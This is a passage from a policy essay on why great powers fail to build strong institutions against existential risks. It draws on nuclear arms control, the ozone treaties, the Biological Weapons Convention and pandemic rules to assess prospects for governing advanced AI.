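Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about the American side. In 2021, they also thought the great powers' interests were less opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been. AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons in other respects, partly because its military value may keep growing, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating.

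### Nathan Sears's theory

The political scientist Nathan Sears used cases like the Baruch Plan to develop a general theory of why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity's survival. He called this "macrosecuritization failure" in the doctoral dissertation he completed shortly before his death in 2023.

His explanation starts from the fact that humanity has no government to act for it, so the great powers decide. Within each of them, two accounts of a danger compete. On one account, the danger threatens everyone and calls for joint action. On the other, the main threat is a rival that might use the technology first, so the country has to strengthen itself. Sears thought that three things determine which account wins:

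- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what they stand to gain;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

When the national account wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the catastrophe, and the powers compete instead of cooperating.

Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and the debate about AI since 2014. He counted the convention as a success and the other two as failures, and found that the main cause of the difference was whether the great powers were in consensus or rivalry.

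His conditions fit the atomic case well. The American monopoly was bound to end, so the distribution of power was unstable. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep the bomb, as did most of the military, and Stalin doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. The conditions were better in 1972, when each side could already destroy the other with nuclear weapons and germ weapons hardly affected the balance.

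Sears's theory explains its one success, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, less well. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. If that makes the convention a failure, Sears has no success to compare with his failures. The United States and the Soviet Union were also still fierce rivals in 1972, when the Americans were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. They agreed about one danger while competing over almost everything else. Sears's cases therefore show that great powers have to agree about the particular danger, which nearly restates the outcome he wanted to explain.

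*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but puts more weight on doubt about the threat and on the weapon's benefits. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity, and nuclear weapons seemed to make war less frequent, which gave leaders a reason to keep them. On this view, even bitter rivals should find it easier to act against a danger that offers neither of them a military advantage, as they did with smallpox.

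Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the system of sovereign states. They argue that states plan as if the world will go on indefinitely, so officials treat nuclear weapons and climate change as permanent conditions that humanity can live with. They find this pattern in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. The climate case is hard to explain on Sears's account, because the Cold War ended during those years and governments still agreed only to a convention without binding limits on emissions. But Uchaev and Kvartalnov's own theory does not easily explain the Montreal Protocol, which the same system of states produced in 1987.

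A third possibility is that nuclear-armed states keep their weapons because deterrence has become part of how they see themselves, as *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues. Britain and France fit this, since they kept their arsenals in the 1990s, when Russia looked least threatening. South Africa fits it less well. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, although the approaching end of apartheid also mattered.

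*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on an effective altruism forum, uses Sears's theory to argue that describing AI as a national race makes a race more likely. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 25 statements by government agencies, scientific bodies and the media, and found a tension between presenting AI as a national security matter and presenting it as a risk to humanity. This fits Sears's description of two competing accounts, but 25 statements are too few to show which one guides policy.

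### What Washington and Moscow did agree on

The record of agreements is better evidence than any of these theories, because it shows what each government was willing to give up.

| Agreement | What it asked of Washington and Moscow | Who inspected them |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) and Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Not to spread nuclear weapons, and to negotiate towards disarmament | The agency, only at civil sites they volunteered |
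| Smallpox eradication (1959–1980) | Vaccine, money and staff | Nobody |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Their biological weapons | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Their chemical weapons | An international organisation |
| New START (2010) | A limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Each other |

The IAEA grew out of a speech President Eisenhower gave at the UN in December 1953, in which he proposed an agency to share atomic technology for peaceful purposes. He didn't ask anyone to disarm first. The Soviet Union initially wanted to discuss banning nuclear weapons first, but later joined the talks. The resulting agency had none of the ownership powers in Baruch's plan, and nobody expected it to inspect American or Soviet weapons programmes.

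The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors their main job. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Moscow especially feared a West German bomb. Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germans would have served, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty. It allows only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs, and its other members have to accept inspections. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy warned of, so the treaty has probably done a lot of good. But Washington and Moscow could agree on it because nearly all the restrictions fell on other countries.

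The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and neither gave up an advantage worth protecting by doing so. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed in 1958 that the WHO eradicate the disease, soon after his country had ended a boycott of the organisation. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the following two decades. The United States provided money and the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign from 1966. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Both superpowers had already eliminated the disease at home, but they had to keep vaccinating for as long as travellers could bring it back. The WHO only coordinated the work, and no country had to open secret sites to a rival.

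The Soviet Union's cooperation on health didn't make it honest about weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that the Soviet military had stockpiled smallpox.

The important change for the Biological Weapons Convention came before the treaty, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His officials thought that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and that germ weapons were unreliable in battle and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten American cities. Moscow had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons alone, and it got a treaty without inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat,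 but in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

The United States has since been the main opponent of inspections. In July 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added them to the convention. American officials said the visits wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Washington had no equal rival at the time, so its refusal suggests that worries about secrecy can block inspections even when great-power competition is weak.

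The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the best example of great powers submitting to an international inspectorate. Its inspectors watched Russia finish destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Governments agreed to this when rivalry was at its lowest, which supports Sears's argument. Even so, American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

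New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side inspect the other's bases, and their officials carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020. This was possible because both countries had equal duties and already had large arsenals, and because counting warheads on a sample of missiles didn't reveal how to destroy the rest. Baruch's plan had none of these advantages. So rivals have accepted inspection of weapons they value, but by each other rather than by an institution with authority over both.

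### The trend since 2023

New START shows that equal terms don't protect an agreement when relations collapse. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. He also wants China to join any new limits. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, at about 600 warheads in early 2025 compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear risks in November 2026 but agreed only to keep talking.

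The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members held their latest review conference in New York in April and May 2026, less than three months after New START expired. A better measure of the treaty's health than these conferences is whether countries that gave up nuclear weapons still think the bargain is worth it while the largest arsenals have no legal limit. Inspections continued even though the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed text.

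American withdrawals have gone well beyond arms control. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The IAEA was not among them. In February the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Objections to international authority in general explain most of the US withdrawal from international institutions better than rivalry with China does. A government that cared only about relative gains would have stayed in the WHO, where China promised an extra $500 million over five years as the US prepared to leave. Better relations with China might therefore not bring the US back.

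The United States and China have started to build separate groups for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan. China presents the organisation as a way to help developing countries share in the technology. In December 2025, State Department official Jacob Helberg launched Pax Silica, in which the United States works with partners such as Japan and South Korea to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI.

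Rival groups of countries make a strong institution harder to build because they weaken its penalties. If one group sold AI products and chips to a country that Trager's proposed standards body had refused to certify, that country would have little reason to change its laws. But the groups could accept each other's safety tests, much as countries accept each other's aircraft certificates.

American controls on chip exports have changed direction more than once. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. In November 2026 the American government tightened the controls again, but Trump's talks with Xi about AI went ahead days later. This is mild evidence that the two countries can compete over technology and still discuss safety, although neither government had to give up anything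 at the meeting.

### How to tell whether rivalry is decisive

The simplest test of whether rivalry prevents a strong institution is whether allies can create one among themselves. The United States, Britain and France all have advanced AI industries and don't expect to fight one another, so if rivalry is the obstacle, they should be able to create an institution whose inspectors can enter one another's laboratories. So far they haven't. That could mean that concerns about sovereignty or doubt about the danger would stand in the way even without rivalry, but fear of falling behind China could also explain it. A clearer test would be whether they would join an allied body whose rules applied only if China accepted the same ones. If they refused even that, rivalry couldn't be the main reason.

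The timing of agreements between rivals would also help answer this question. Rivalry looks decisive if rivals accept inspection only when relations improve and abandon it when they worsen, as happened with New START, but more like a hindrance if Washington and Beijing agree to inspect each other's data centres while they are still at odds over chips and Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, but it mainly restricted other countries. A treaty on the largest AI models would have to restrict the United States and China themselves.

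A narrower gap between American and Chinese AI would test two opposing predictions. Zaidi and Dafoe's history suggests that equal powers can more easily agree on a fair bargain, because neither has a monopoly to lose. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, close competitors take the most risks. If China catches up and both governments accept equal limits, American reluctance to give up a lead will seem to have been the main obstacle. If they cut back on safety testing instead, closer rivalry will have made agreement harder.

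## Do small first steps lead to stronger institutions?

Rivals that refuse a strong institution may still accept a hotline, a shared procedure for testing AI models, or a ban on one especially polluting kind of weapons test. Supporters of national policy and targeted cooperation expect such steps to make a stronger institution easier to build later. Some supporters of a global body fear that governments will stop there. The Cold War test ban and the protection of the ozone layer each provide evidence for both views.

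### Stepping stones and substitutes

A small step can lead to a larger one in several ways. Officials who regularly deal with each other learn which promises the other side keeps. A new agency hires people who understand the subject and would like to do more. Companies that have paid to meet a rule want their competitors to meet it too. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) describes a "transformationalist" school that relies on this kind of growth. Its members would invite nearly every state into an agreement, ask little of them at first, decide almost everything unanimously and avoid penalties. They expect discussion and new information to change what states want.

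The risk is that a small first step replaces the larger one. People who press for action often care most about the harm they can see, so a measure that removes that harm can satisfy them while leaving most of the danger. Politicians can also cite the measure as proof that they have acted.

An example with invented numbers shows when substitution does damage. Suppose governments adopt a measure when public pressure for it exceeds their resistance. Pressure to limit a dangerous technology is 10, of which 7 comes from worry about pollution and 3 from fear of catastrophe. Resistance to ending the pollution is 6, and resistance to a full ban is 12. Governments end the pollution, and pressure falls to 3. Pressure was 2 short of what a full ban needed and is now 9 short, so the ban is harder to achieve unless the first measure also cuts resistance to it to 5 or less. But the first measure didn't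 prevent a ban that year, because a pressure of 10 wasn't enough for one. It does damage only if pressure would otherwise have risen past 12. Anyone who claims that a small step replaced a larger one therefore has to show that the larger one was achievable, or soon would have been.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline, which they first used in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite links and to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later carried the notifications that missile treaties required.

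The teletype hotline did lead to a permanent office, but that took 24 years. The hotline itself never limited what either side could build. Downs would call it a coordination agreement, meaning one that neither side can gain by breaking, like an agreed procedure for emergencies at sea. Such agreements need no enforcement and are easier to reach when mistrust is high. For the same reason, they give governments little practice at the harder task of keeping promises they could gain by breaking.

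### The Partial Test Ban

Nuclear tests frightened the public mainly because of fallout. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk. A large protest movement grew in response. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 and began negotiating a ban, but tests resumed in 1961.

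American, British and Soviet negotiators first wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they disagreed over how many inspections a year to allow for checking whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. According to an IAEA account, Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962. The Americans wanted seven. In May 1963, 34 American senators proposed leaving out underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy had envisioned a test ban as a first step to nuclear disarmament. The treaty the three governments concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating without entering the other's territory.

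The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2023) that the test ban treaty was a turning point that eased hostility between the superpowers and proved they could agree to limit nuclear weapons. Other treaties followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972. The number of nuclear weapons in the world eventually fell from about 70,000 to 12,500.

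Wittner's account also supports the case for substitution. Once fallout was no longer a major public concern, pressure to stop testing declined, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, says the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

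The movement collapsed quickly. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) found that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. Boyer found that when the Senate debated a missile defense system in the late 1960s, the argument stayed mostly among specialists.

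The treaty was not the only cause of the movement's decline. The Cuban crisis had passed, relations with Moscow were improving, and, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, a decade of campaigning had exhausted some activists. The polls compare 1959 with 1965, so they can't separate these effects. Still, substitution explains why a movement driven largely by fear of fallout would fade when the fallout stopped. *Disarmament Movements in the United States* makes the same point about mothers who had joined because they feared fallout in their children's milk.

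It is less clear that the partial ban prevented a full one. Governments had already failed to agree on inspections, and two thirds of the US Senate would have had to accept whatever number of inspections the negotiators chose. A full ban was probably out of reach in 1963. The harm came later, when governments that might have agreed on a full ban faced little public pressure to do so. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit the size of underground tests, and that agreement didn't take effect until 1990. Negotiators finished a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it still isn't in force.

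Wittner's claim that the treaty led to disarmament is also weaker than the order of events suggests. The world's nuclear stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, after a second mass protest movement and a change of Soviet leadership. The test ban more plausibly helped bring about agreements that required little sacrifice from the superpowers, such as the one keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed.

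The treaty's amendment procedure did little to strengthen it. Any change needed the votes of a majority of members, including all three original ones. In January 1991 members held a conference to turn the partial ban into a complete one, but the United States opposed the change and, as an original member, could block it alone.

### How the ozone treaties grew

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. American consumers reacted before their government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and in March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans.

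At first, the ban on CFCs in spray cans took the place of further regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) studies this period through DuPont, which made more than half of America's CFCs. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending the rules to other uses, but public interest had waned once CFCs were out of spray cans. New reports also cut the predicted loss of ozone from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction from the ban.

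But the ban also gave American producers a reason to want international rules. They had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of it, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Another American law would have put American producers further behind, whereas a treaty would bind the Europeans too.

Governments had meanwhile taken a small international step with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to cooperate on research but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, it also created a legal framework for later agreements and a permanent office, the Ozone Secretariat. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted.

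In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was an important reason. Ordinary CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed regulation to create a market for the substitutes. It also preferred a compromise treaty to a faster phase-out under American law.

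In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. They also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries, whose consumption was growing rapidly. Every UN member state has since joined. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the treaties with helping to avoid two million cases of skin cancer a year.

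The ozone case supports the stepping-stone view better than the test ban does, because the same agreement became both stricter and larger. But the national ban alone didn't produce this result. Almost nothing happened for seven years, until alarming new evidence restarted the process. The ban mainly helped by giving the biggest producer a commercial reason to support a treaty before that evidence came.

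### Which of these advantages existential risks share

The ozone negotiators had three advantages that are hard to find elsewhere.

| Advantage | Ozone | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Fewer than six major companies | A small number of companies, for now | Many laboratories, though fewer companies sell synthetic DNA | Nine states |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, at little cost to most users | Narrower AI systems for some tasks | Safer methods for some research | Conventional weapons, in part |
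| A dominant state that wants a treaty | The United States, the largest producer and consumer | The United States leads but rejects international control | None | None |

AI shares the first advantage, a small number of producers. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so regulators know whom to watch, though this would change if training became much cheaper. AI mostly lacks the second advantage, an easy substitute. A company told not to build a more capable model can't sell its customers something equivalent, whereas refrigerator owners hardly noticed which gas was inside. Substitutes are easier to find when only a particular dangerous capability is restricted. A hospital could use an AI system that reads scans without needing one that can also break into computer networks.

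The third gap is the most serious. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that the ozone treaties were a poor guide to climate change, where a few industries would bear the costs of benefits spread widely. A cap on training AI models would have the same problem, because the largest American companies would lose the most. But companies' interests may differ, as DuPont's differed from its rivals'. A developer that already pays for outside tests would gain from a rule that made its competitors pay too, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face have asked the Security Council for common testing standards. This suggests that an AI treaty could more easily begin with testing, which some developers want, than with a cap, which would impose costs on them all.

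### Ingram's stepping stones for nuclear disarmament

Paul Ingram designed the Stepping Stones Approach to make deliberate use of small steps. He did so at the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that works on nuclear risks. BASIC's *Stepping Stones to Disarmament* (2019) presented it as a way around a deadlock in which some nuclear-armed states blocked disarmament proposals because they saw them as too big a leap of faith.

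Ingram (2024), in *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy*, sets out five stages that governments repeat as often as necessary:

1. They describe the world they would like to reach, without insisting on a particular version of it.
2. They study the obstacles together, including the reasons why nuclear-armed states value their weapons.
3. They make proposals as invitations to talk, and treat a counter-proposal as a success.
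4. Nuclear-armed states take an early, modest step.
5. Everyone reviews what happened and adapts the next proposal.

For example, a nuclear-armed state might agree to discuss its policy of launching missiles when it detects an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Critics of that policy fear that a false alarm could start a war. Giving up the policy would fully address their concern, but a first step might be only to explain how the state guards against false alarms. Even this has a drawback, because military leaders think uncertainty about their plans helps deter an enemy.

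The Approach asks nuclear-armed states to rely less on their nuclear weapons as a way of improving relations. Some of these states' officials told Ingram privately that relations had to improve first, because reducing reliance during rivalry might look weak and encourage an attack. The same problem of what should come first divided Baruch and Gromyko on a larger scale in 1946.

Sixteen governments without nuclear weapons adopted the Approach in June 2019 as the Stockholm Initiative. According to Ingram (2021), their foreign ministers had met in person four times by the end of 2021, and some of the nuclear-armed states had responded warmly. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This was the kind of modest step Ingram wanted, although it is hard to say how much the sixteen governments contributed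 to it. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders began making nuclear threats.

The Initiative's supporters spent much of the following year discussing its future in meetings that BASIC helped to run. Ingram admitted in 2024 that progress on disarmament "is not happening". By March 2026, after New START had expired, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's research centre, CGSR (2026), concluded that there was more reason for pessimism than hope about disarmament.

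This failure shows a weakness in the method's design. Every step depended on nuclear-armed states choosing to take it, and the sixteen governments had no reward for those that did or penalty for those that didn't. The failure doesn't refute the method, though, since no form of diplomacy did much for disarmament after 2022.

### What helps a first step to grow

Downs tested the transformationalists' advice on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen followed it closely, starting out inclusive and undemanding. Seven started with a smaller group and stronger enforcement, then admitted other countries. Nearly a third of the inclusive agreements appear to have achieved nothing. The typical agreement that started small changed its members' behaviour 53% more than the typical inclusive one, on a scale that Downs admits is crude. The agreements that started small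 also increased their membership by 308% on average, which would take a group of ten to about 41.

Seven agreements are too few to prove much, and governments may have chosen strict rules where they already expected to succeed. Downs also warns that starting small may not work in security, where an agreement that leaves out the most reluctant states can be almost worthless. A ban on dangerous AI training that covered only Finland, Norway and Barbados would be an example.

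Other scholars value openness more. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes institutions that develop through continual revision and open participation. The ozone treaties combined openness and frequent revision with trade restrictions on countries that did not join.

The history suggests that four features help a first step grow. A review clause makes governments reconsider the rules on a fixed date, even if nobody is campaigning. Permanent staff keep working on the problem after public interest fades. Room for new members lets the agreement spread, and members-only benefits give outsiders a reason to join.

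| First step | Review | Permanent staff | New members | Benefits only for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | No fixed date; three states could each block changes | None | Any state | None, since cleaner air reaches everyone |
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years | Ozone Secretariat | Any state | Trade in controlled chemicals; later, money |
| Stockholm Initiative | Meetings of ministers | None of its own | A group of sixteen | None |

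The Limited Test Ban Treaty attracted members easily. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013) counted 124 members and credited the treaty with a worldwide norm against atmospheric tests. But the treaty never became stricter. The Montreal Protocol had a better procedure for that, because its members could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the decision bound all of them.

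European integration also grew from a demanding start. In 1951 six countries created a shared market for coal and steel and gave a common authority, with its own staff, power over those industries. Britain stayed out, then joined the resulting European Community in 1973. Downs doubts that the Community would have developed as quickly if France and Germany had begun with something weak enough for Britain to accept. The Financial Action Task Force also started small and then spread. None of the four features guarantees growth, and governments may include them mainly in agreements they already want to expand.

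### Today's AI rules and the US–China channel

The European AI Act has most of these features. The European Commission has a permanent AI Office, can change the computing threshold for the strictest rules without a new law, and must regularly evaluate the Act. Only companies that comply may sell in the European market. Other countries can't join the Act without joining the EU or its single market, but they can copy it or agree to accept its tests.

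American state laws have fewer features that could lead to stronger institutions. California requires officials to recommend updates to its law every year from 2027, and New York is setting up an office with its own staff. California's approach has also spread to New York and Illinois, which passed similar laws, but these laws give other countries no reason to do the same. The state laws could also create a group with an interest in further rules, since auditors and testing companies will earn more if other governments require their services.

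The White House Accord looks more like a substitute for a law than a step toward one, because politicians can cite a voluntary promise when they oppose legislation. It could still lead to a law if Congress based binding standards on the companies' standards. Auditors would already have tested them, and companies that met them would have less reason to object.

The US–China channel has almost none of these features so far. Neither government has announced a review date, named the staff who would answer a notice, or said whether other countries could take part. The channel most resembles the 1963 hotline, so it is reasonable to expect better communication and perhaps a permanent office, but not limits on AI development. If the two governments added joint research on verification, they would be preparing for agreements that one side could gain by breaking.

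The channel is also unlikely to do much harm by taking the place of stronger measures. The public barely knows about it, so it relieves little pressure for them, and a binding treaty between the two countries isn't currently achievable. Laws aimed at visible harms carry a greater risk of this. If governments stopped AI agents from breaking into hospitals and banks, many voters might think the problem was solved, even though companies were still building systems that nobody could control.

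### What to look for by 2028

Four developments would favour the stepping-stone view:

- Washington and Beijing publish a list of reportable incidents, appoint permanent staff, and use the channel for a real incident.
- Large AI companies that have to follow European or state rules lobby for the same rules abroad, as DuPont did.
- Europe and at least one other large market accept each other's safety tests and make market access depend on them.
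- Congress passes a law at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

The substitution view would gain support if governments cited the Accord or the channel as a reason to reject stronger measures, or if companies backed a weak federal law mainly because it cancelled stricter state ones. Polls could test this view more directly. If concern about catastrophic AI risk fell faster in California, New York and Illinois than in similar states without such laws, the laws would probably be relieving pressure. Those three states differ from others in many ways, so the test should compare changes in opinion rather than levels.

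Evidence that small steps weaken demand for stronger rules will appear sooner than evidence that they lead to stronger institutions. The Student Peace Union collapsed within a year of the test ban, but nine years passed between the American ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol. If the small steps of 2025 and 2026 are weakening demand, the effect could be visible by 2028. If they are leading to a stronger institution, the clearest evidence by then may be no more than an office with a staff and a date for its next review.

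## Does a disaster make a strong institution possible?

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole moved governments faster than seven years of smaller steps had. In the essay reprinted in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, Toby Ord hopes that new crises could likewise move a body for existential risk "from unthinkable to inevitable", as the Second World War did for the UN. If he is right, governments might accept after a bad enough shock what they refused in 2026.

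Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe itself, so the crisis that prompts a strong institution would have to be smaller and come first. Suppose a disaster that could serve as a warning happens every 20 years on average, and one in ten leads to a strong institution. A strong institution then has a 0.5% chance of appearing each year. Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, is about 0.18% a year, so the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or a little over a quarter. The 20 years and the one in ten are invented, and some dangers may give no warning at all, such as an engineered pathogen that could kill most people the first time it escaped.

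Governments also tend to prepare for a repeat of the disaster they have just had. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first atomic test, and the text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

### Four crises compared

| Crisis | Deaths | Agreement | Time to adoption | Authority granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Perhaps 70 million | UN Charter, June 1945 | Nearly six years from the outbreak; seven weeks from Germany's surrender | Enforcing, subject to the veto |
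| Chernobyl | About 30 within months; later deaths disputed | Two nuclear accident conventions, September 1986 | Five months | A duty to warn; help is optional |
| SARS | 916 | International Health Regulations, May 2005 | Two years and two months from the WHO's global alert | Duties to report and prepare, without penalties |
| Covid-19 | 7 million recorded, perhaps 20 million in all | Amended regulations, June 2024; Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | More than four years; more than five | Similar to 2005; the Pandemic Agreement is not yet open for signature |

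Governments could adopt the 1986 conventions quickly partly because the conventions required so little of them. Under the first, a country whose accident could send dangerous radiation across a border must immediately warn the countries that might be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and tell them when, where and how the accident happened. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is optional. The second convention covers help after an accident. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each country that receives a request decides whether it can help and on what terms. Neither convention lets the agency close an unsafe reactor. But the duty to warn took effect 31 days after governments adopted it, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, four of them international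 organisations.

The 2005 health regulations required more of states. By the 1990s the old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could act only on information from governments, as Baker and Fidler (2006) explain in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. This dependence on governments was a serious weakness in early 2003, when China hid the extent of its SARS outbreak. The WHO used other sources and advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto, without clear legal power to do so. The new regulations gave it a legal basis for much of what it had improvised. They also oblige states to report possible emergencies promptly, maintain a contact office, and build a minimum capacity to detect outbreaks, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*.

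The number of deaths doesn't predict the response. SARS killed 916 people in 32 countries and regions, according to WHO figures in *Challenges and Approaches of the Global Governance of Public Health Under COVID-19*. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Afterwards, the WHO reorganised its emergency work, but states did not change the International Health Regulations. *The Ebola Outbreak* blames member states, among others, for failing to pursue WHO reforms that people had called for since the 1990s.

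### What made the difference

The three quicker agreements all began with work that officials had done before or during the crisis. American officials were already planning a postwar organisation in the middle of the war. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of a draft of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, and fifty countries amended it in San Francisco the following spring. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, governments settled for voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance, which the IAEA published in 1984 and 1985. In the summer of 1986, after Chernobyl, experts turned them into draft conventions in about four weeks. The WHO had been revising its health regulations since 1995 when SARS made the work urgent. After Covid-19, negotiators had no draft pandemic treaty to start from.

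It also helped when governments agreed on what had happened. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident. They blamed the operators too much and the reactor's design too little, but the account was good enough for governments to negotiate on. Laboratories identified the SARS virus within weeks of the WHO's alert, whereas governments still dispute where the Covid-19 virus came from.

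Rivalry between the great powers mattered less than how they interpreted the event. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international early warning system less than three weeks after Chernobyl, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the conventions while still Cold War rivals. Either country could have an accident, so a rule about accidents didn't look like a punishment for Moscow. In 2020, by contrast, Trump blamed China for the pandemic, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

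These conditions better explain how quickly governments agreed than how much authority they gave up. All of them were present after Chernobyl in 1986, but the main duty governments accepted was to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Of the four cases, only the Second World War produced a body with the power to enforce its decisions. The governments that designed it had just defeated their main enemies, and they used the veto to exempt themselves from enforcement.

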